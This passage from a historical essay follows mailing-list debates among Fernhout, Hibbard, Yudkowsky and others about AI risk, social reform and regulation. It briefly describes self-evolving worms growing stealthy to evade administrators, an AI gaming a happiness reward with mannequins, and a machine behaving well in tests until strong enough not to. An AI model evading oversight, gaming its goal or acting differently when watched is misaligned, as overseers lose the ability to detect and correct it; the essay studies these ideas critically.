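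Fernhout replied that immune systems had taken tens of millions of years to evolve, so nobody should expect to build a perfect digital one on the first try. He added that people who discover an infected computer often find that their backups have long been infected too. The point about backups is good, but the one about immune systems is a problem for his own argument, because if digital evolution is fast enough to produce piranha, it may be fast enough to produce defences. He needs a reason to think the attackers would stay ahead long enough to do irreversible damage. One possible reason is that an attacker has to find only a single weakness while a defender has to protect everything, but Fernhout didn't develop it.

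Samantha Atkins, another participant, thought that destructive viruses were harder to make than they seemed and not very difficult to watch for. Fernhout responded by citing an indictment from that week over the theft of data from 130 million credit cards. According to a security analysis he quoted, the attacks appeared preventable with common controls. This example supports him better than Tierra does, because the companies had failed to protect their customers when they could have, and no program had to evolve for thieves to take advantage. Fernhout asked what identity theft would mean once someone could steal a backup of a personality.

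Bishop did not discuss the piranha in the thread. He said that enthusiasts for uploading didn't know how to do it, and that work on brain implants or tissue cultures might be more productive. Eugen Leitl, a long-standing Extropian, replied with a published roadmap for brain emulation and said the field first needed a machine that could scan a whole mouse brain in a couple of years. Bishop had already commented on the letters in October 2008. He found the 1992 essay weak but told Fernhout that the critiques of Kurzweil "do better addressing the topics at hand". Fernhout pointed out that he had written the critiques eight to ten years after the essay.

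Fernhout is also more pessimistic in the letters than in the essay. In 1992 he already thought that no built-in laws could prevent the evolution of rogue machines that reproduced for their own sake. He expected humans to try to exterminate them, fail, and then reach a compromise, as nations do by treaty. He thought space had room for both, but he saw much less chance of them keeping out of each other's way inside a computer, where every program needs the same memory and processors.

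Bishop was right that Extropians had discussed this before. In October 2000 Leitl, in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, told Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute that the real dangers were military research and "renegade authors of Net worms using evolutionary algorithms". He argued that software that had to survive administrators hunting it and taking away its hardware would evolve to be stealthy, cunning and sparing with resources. This is very close to the piranha argument Fernhout made in the August 2009 thread.

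Leitl did not consider the Institute a considerable threat, partly because it had few resources and partly because it had sworn off evolutionary methods. Brian Atkins had himself called the Institute "the least of your worries". Leitl still warned that evolution might come in "via the back door" once code began rewriting code, and asked the Institute to keep reviewing its goals and design. He drew the opposite conclusion from Fernhout about uploading, which he thought was about the only thing that could save humanity in the long run.

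The Institute's answer to predatory programs, at least in principle, was that one Friendly AI well ahead of all other software could guard the network and stop them before they spread. Fernhout scorned protective AIs made by secretive, competing companies, and the Institute was a non-profit. But it planned to develop its seed AI in private, and if several teams were racing to finish first, even a non-profit would be under pressure to cut corners.

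Fernhout's last exchange with Samantha Atkins was about how much anyone can do about that pressure. He had asked who decides the direction of progress. "No one decides," she wrote, arguing that innovations simply happen, people adopt them or don't, and no group is wise enough to choose for everyone. Fernhout saw some truth in this but found it fatalistic in a world economy driven by short-term profit without regard for the risks it creates for others. Following Winner, he held that the best time for a moral choice about a technology is when people are deciding whether to create it. For example, they could choose to develop better killer robots or better RepRaps, which are 3D printers that can make many of their own parts.

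Fernhout's own account of organisations implies that this choice is harder than it sounds. An engineer who improves killer robots can resign, but the company will hire another. If the company gives up the contract, a rival will take it. The choice will make much difference only if the engineer can afford to refuse and rival companies face the same limits.

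## Changing society before the machines arrive

Fernhout's remedy was to change what people want from machines before the machines become very powerful. According to The World Transformed, he thinks the century's main problem is the irony that people own "technologies of abundance" but are still "thinking in terms of scarcity". In an undated statement for the same website, Fernhout compared this to two thirsty people who have just discovered a Great Lake and try to drown each other in it because each is afraid there won't be enough water. He made the same complaint about finance as about drones, saying that people create "sociopathic" AIs to corner a market when they could create compassionate ones and ask them how to get beyond an economy of greed and fear.

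Fernhout argued that technology amplifies whatever people use it for, and that people who expect shortages use it to compete, ration and guard what they have. If they still think that way when machine intelligence surpasses their own, he reasoned, the most powerful machines will be weapons and tools of commercial rivalry, and whatever comes next will develop from them. Society's direction before a Singularity may therefore affect what follows it. Fernhout agreed that better technology would make social problems easier to solve, but he thought that society's direction might already be set by then.

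### Anissimov's warning and Fernhout's reply

The clearest test of this reasoning came in September 2009, when a subscriber named Ryan forwarded a post from Michael Anissimov's blog to p2p-research. According to Sentient Developments' *Michael Anissimov guest blogging in June* (2009), Anissimov was the Institute's media director and also raised money for it. He thought giving up dangerous technologies was infeasible, and wanted to deal with their risks by speeding up beneficial ones, especially Friendly AI. A month after the exchange, the podcaster Cobb (2009) interviewed him as an organiser of the Institute's Singularity Summit. The post was on his own blog and wasn't an official statement, but it repeated the Institute's usual warning.

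The post promoted Anissimov's list of ten reasons to develop safe AI. It ended with an answer to Jamais Cascio, who had accused people like Anissimov of having no interest in culture. "It's not a matter of dancing, it's a matter of survival," Anissimov wrote, then warned that if the first seed AI were programmed wrongly, it would kill everyone.

Fernhout went through the ten reasons one at a time, mostly pointing to things that already exist. He suggested elephants, whales and dolphins for people who don't find human cultures exotic enough, and Google for those who need help organising data. He also suggested that people use the emotions they have before engineering new ones, and quoted Adam Smith on compassion. These are good jokes with a serious point, but they don't address the last reason on the list, that AI is coming anyway and had better be safe.

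Fernhout told the story of the lunar bombing and questioned whether there would be only one AI. He also argued that society should get its "moral house in order first" because a Singularity might reflect human values.

Fernhout didn't explain how a Singularity would reflect anyone's values, but his statement for The World Transformed suggests two ways. One is that people build machines for the purposes they already have, which is plausible. The other is that a rational, amoral AI might judge humans by their own ethical standards. He mentioned a report that American drones had killed three children in Pakistan, and asked what such a machine would do. This second idea is much more speculative, because an AI that wanted the planet's raw materials would have no obvious reason to consult human ethics.

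Yudkowsky had already given a different answer to the problem of human morals, in a May 2003 email that Hibbard keeps on his website. He agreed that society's morals were flawed, and thought people of the future would almost certainly see those of today as barbarians. But he wanted an AI to acquire the human capacity for moral improvement, so that it would not be stuck with the morality of its makers' time. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. If engineers could build an AI capable of moral improvement, society would not have to finish its moral reforms first, but it would still need people who wanted to build one and could get the money.

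Anissimov had not been addressing Fernhout, and there is no sign that he replied. p2p-research's *October 2009 Archives by date* (2009) has no message under the same heading in the first half of the month, although Fernhout posted to the list frequently.

### The reforms

Fernhout ended his reply with about a dozen reforms, from renewable energy to ending the drug war. In the later statement he wrote that each had its own benefits, but that their greatest value lay in showing people that a different world was possible. He did not connect every reform to AI. He did so for mutual security, but for the other four reforms below, the last column is an inference from his wider argument.

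| Reform | What Fernhout wanted | How it might change the AI that people build |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic income** | $2,000 a month for every person | Engineers could refuse harmful work |
| **Universal health care** | Medicare for all, at any age | Employees could quit without losing medical cover |
| **Gift economy** | Free sharing of surplus goods, software and designs | More developers could work in the open, with no rival to beat |
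| **Local production** | 3D printers that make things like solar panels from open designs | Governments would have fewer shortages to fight over |
| **Mutual security** | Safety that includes other countries | Armies would have less reason to build competing robots and AIs |

Of these social changes, Fernhout relies most on a basic income. Twelve days before he answered Anissimov, Fernhout (2009), in *mass production and p2p production, was ecovillage and communities*, discussed Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses, tested them and analysed the results. He was glad to see machines take over dull work with nasty chemicals, but he worried about young researchers with student debts in a society "where you are either employed or destitute". He recommended a basic income and far more public spending on research. A guaranteed income would also help an engineer who wants to turn down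 a contract for killer robots, but it would not stop a colleague from taking the job for a higher salary or because he believes in it.

The cost is a serious problem. In the early 2010s, paying $2,000 a month to each of seven billion people would have cost about $168 trillion a year, more than the world economy produced. A worldwide payment that large needs the abundance that advanced machines are supposed to bring, so it can hardly come before them. In the United States, the payments would have cost about $7.5 trillion a year, nearly half of national output, which is at least arithmetically possible.

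Fernhout discussed how scarcity makes technology dangerous more fully in his June 2010 talk outline. He paired mutual security, an idea he took from Morton Deutsch, with Amory Lovins's idea of intrinsic security, which means building infrastructure robust enough not to need constant defence. He also asked why creative people should have to do genetic engineering in their kitchens, without containment equipment, when society could afford thousands of safe public laboratories. This is one of his best examples, because the danger comes from carelessness and poor equipment, and sharing resources would reduce it. The same might be true of amateurs experimenting with AI, though public laboratories would also give more people access to dangerous tools.

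On the last slide he compared the Singularity to the Mirror of Erised in the Harry Potter books, which shows people what they most desire, and hinted that a successful capitalist would see more capitalism. He asked how the Singularity would look if society put a basic income, a gift economy or healthier local communities in place before going any further. He also compared passing through a Singularity to a space probe swinging around a planet, and wondered whether progressive movements and transhumanists might have a reason to work together.

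The comparison with a probe supports early action, since a small change in a probe's approach to a planet can greatly change its course afterwards. But engineers can aim a probe because they know the planet's mass and the laws of motion, and nobody has comparable knowledge of society and AI. The comparison also fits the Institute's case for working on the design of the first self-improving AI, since Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that AI's origin and shape might influence civilisation far into the future.

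### Whether there is time

Fernhout wanted reform to come first, but he didn't think anyone could delay the technology. He wrote that society could neither go back nor stand still, so reform has to move faster than the machines' development. Reform has been discouragingly slow so far. His last slide quotes a 1964 memorandum that already attacked the link between jobs and income, and 46 years later most people still lived by their wages.

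The Institute's writers had reasons to think that nobody could delay advanced AI. They doubted that anyone could easily enforce a treaty. They also thought the last stage might be sudden, because there might be a surplus of hardware by the time someone wrote the right software. Yudkowsky (2002) added in *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, part of an argument with Leitl on the Extropians list, that efforts to slow research down hold back the wrong people, because they stop non-profits and universities before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states.

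Fernhout never answered this, but he could have given a fairly good reply. His reforms would weaken the motives for racing without forbidding any research. He wanted to move America's military budget, which he put at a trillion dollars a year, into robust infrastructure for everyone. That would curb military projects first, the reverse of the order Yudkowsky feared, although only in the country that made the change. Even partial reforms might help, since Fernhout claimed only that a fairer world would make a good outcome much more likely.

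This reply is much stronger if the change takes decades than if it takes weeks. The Institute accepted part of it anyway. The 2010 paper's list of research the Institute wanted to encourage includes methods for international cooperation and for avoiding an arms race. The competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win such a race.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that AI should be regulated by law because the most dangerous AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and the corporations and governments that owned these computers would choose the AIs' values. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could make governments regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development. Hibbard wanted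 to restrain these organisations whatever their goals, which Fernhout hoped to change. Unlike Fernhout's programme, a law also binds a company's rivals.

The Institute had written that any regulations Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable". It expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get Friendliness right. Yudkowsky defended this position in a May 2003 email, writing that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger is someone doing it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to profit would not rule the world, because it would not understand AI well enough to get what it asked for. He added that anyone who could give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it fair ones.

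The last point is weak, because people who can do something fairly don't necessarily want to. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone with such deep understanding would use it for something so "small and mean", but this relies heavily on a guess about character. He also conceded that ordinary politics might be the way to deal with AIs that have major social effects but can't rapidly improve themselves. This covers much of what Fernhout worried about, including military robots and the loss of jobs.

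Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of regulation, and then drafted a proposal. Any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations a second, would have to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines, chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and treaties would set up international inspections. In a looser version, the government would license private projects and put inspectors in their design teams.

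Hibbard also responded to the worry that regulation would slow down careful projects. He argued that it would slow down illegal projects too, because they would have to hide their computers and staff, and that a government project could have far more money. This argument is convincing as long as AI requires huge, visible facilities. Hibbard acknowledged that a project might reach human-level intelligence with much less computing power, in which case his plan would have to change. He also thought regulation would be counterproductive until machines showed real intelligence. He expected years or decades between that point and the Singularity, and without that time his plan would also come too late.

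Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He wrote, in an extract that Hibbard preserved, that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Institute.

Nine years later the Institute sounded different. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, called the political problem very hard and wasn't sure whether the technical one was harder. He thought slowing AI down would be very difficult but not impossible, for instance by persuading a few leading researchers to change course. Hibbard was now the one who considered it impossible. He also wanted AI to eliminate poverty instead of causing it by taking away people's livelihoods, which is almost exactly Fernhout's position. These Institute texts answer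 the general argument that politics should come first, but none of them replies to Fernhout himself.

### Good motives and a badly specified goal

Hibbard's draft law also shows how a fair society could still go wrong. He meant well, wanted democratic control, and chose a goal few voters would object to, which was happiness. The machine would measure it with a program that experts had trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected, in a passage Hibbard quoted in his reply, that an AI could satisfy this goal with drugs, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work properly until it had the physical power to replace people.

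Hibbard replied that any truly intelligent machine would learn that human happiness involves family, food, freedom and friends. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Yudkowsky used a similar example with tiny molecular smiley faces, and *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's protest that a superintelligence would not be fooled by them. Hibbard was probably right, but an AI could know that a smiley face isn't a person and still make smiley faces, if those are what its goal counts. Muehlhauser made the same point in 2012 when he told Hibbard that capability does not imply motivation.

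A peaceful country with a basic income and free health care could pass Hibbard's law and still end up with the mannequins. Fernhout never claimed that his reforms would rule out such accidents. In the 2010 outline he hoped for a world in which people's collective ability to create, monitor and respond would outweigh the ability to destroy. The best defense of his view, which he did not spell out, is that a less competitive society would be better at catching mistakes. Its developers could test for longer, show their work to outsiders, and abandon a bad design without going bankrupt.

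That would help much more with mistakes people can see and reverse than with a machine that behaves well in every test because it isn't yet strong enough to do anything else. Testers could catch such a machine only if they knew what to look for, and finding that out is the kind of research the Institute wanted. Fernhout favoured much more public research, so his society could easily fund this work, but he didn't include it among the reforms he listed in his answer to Anissimov.
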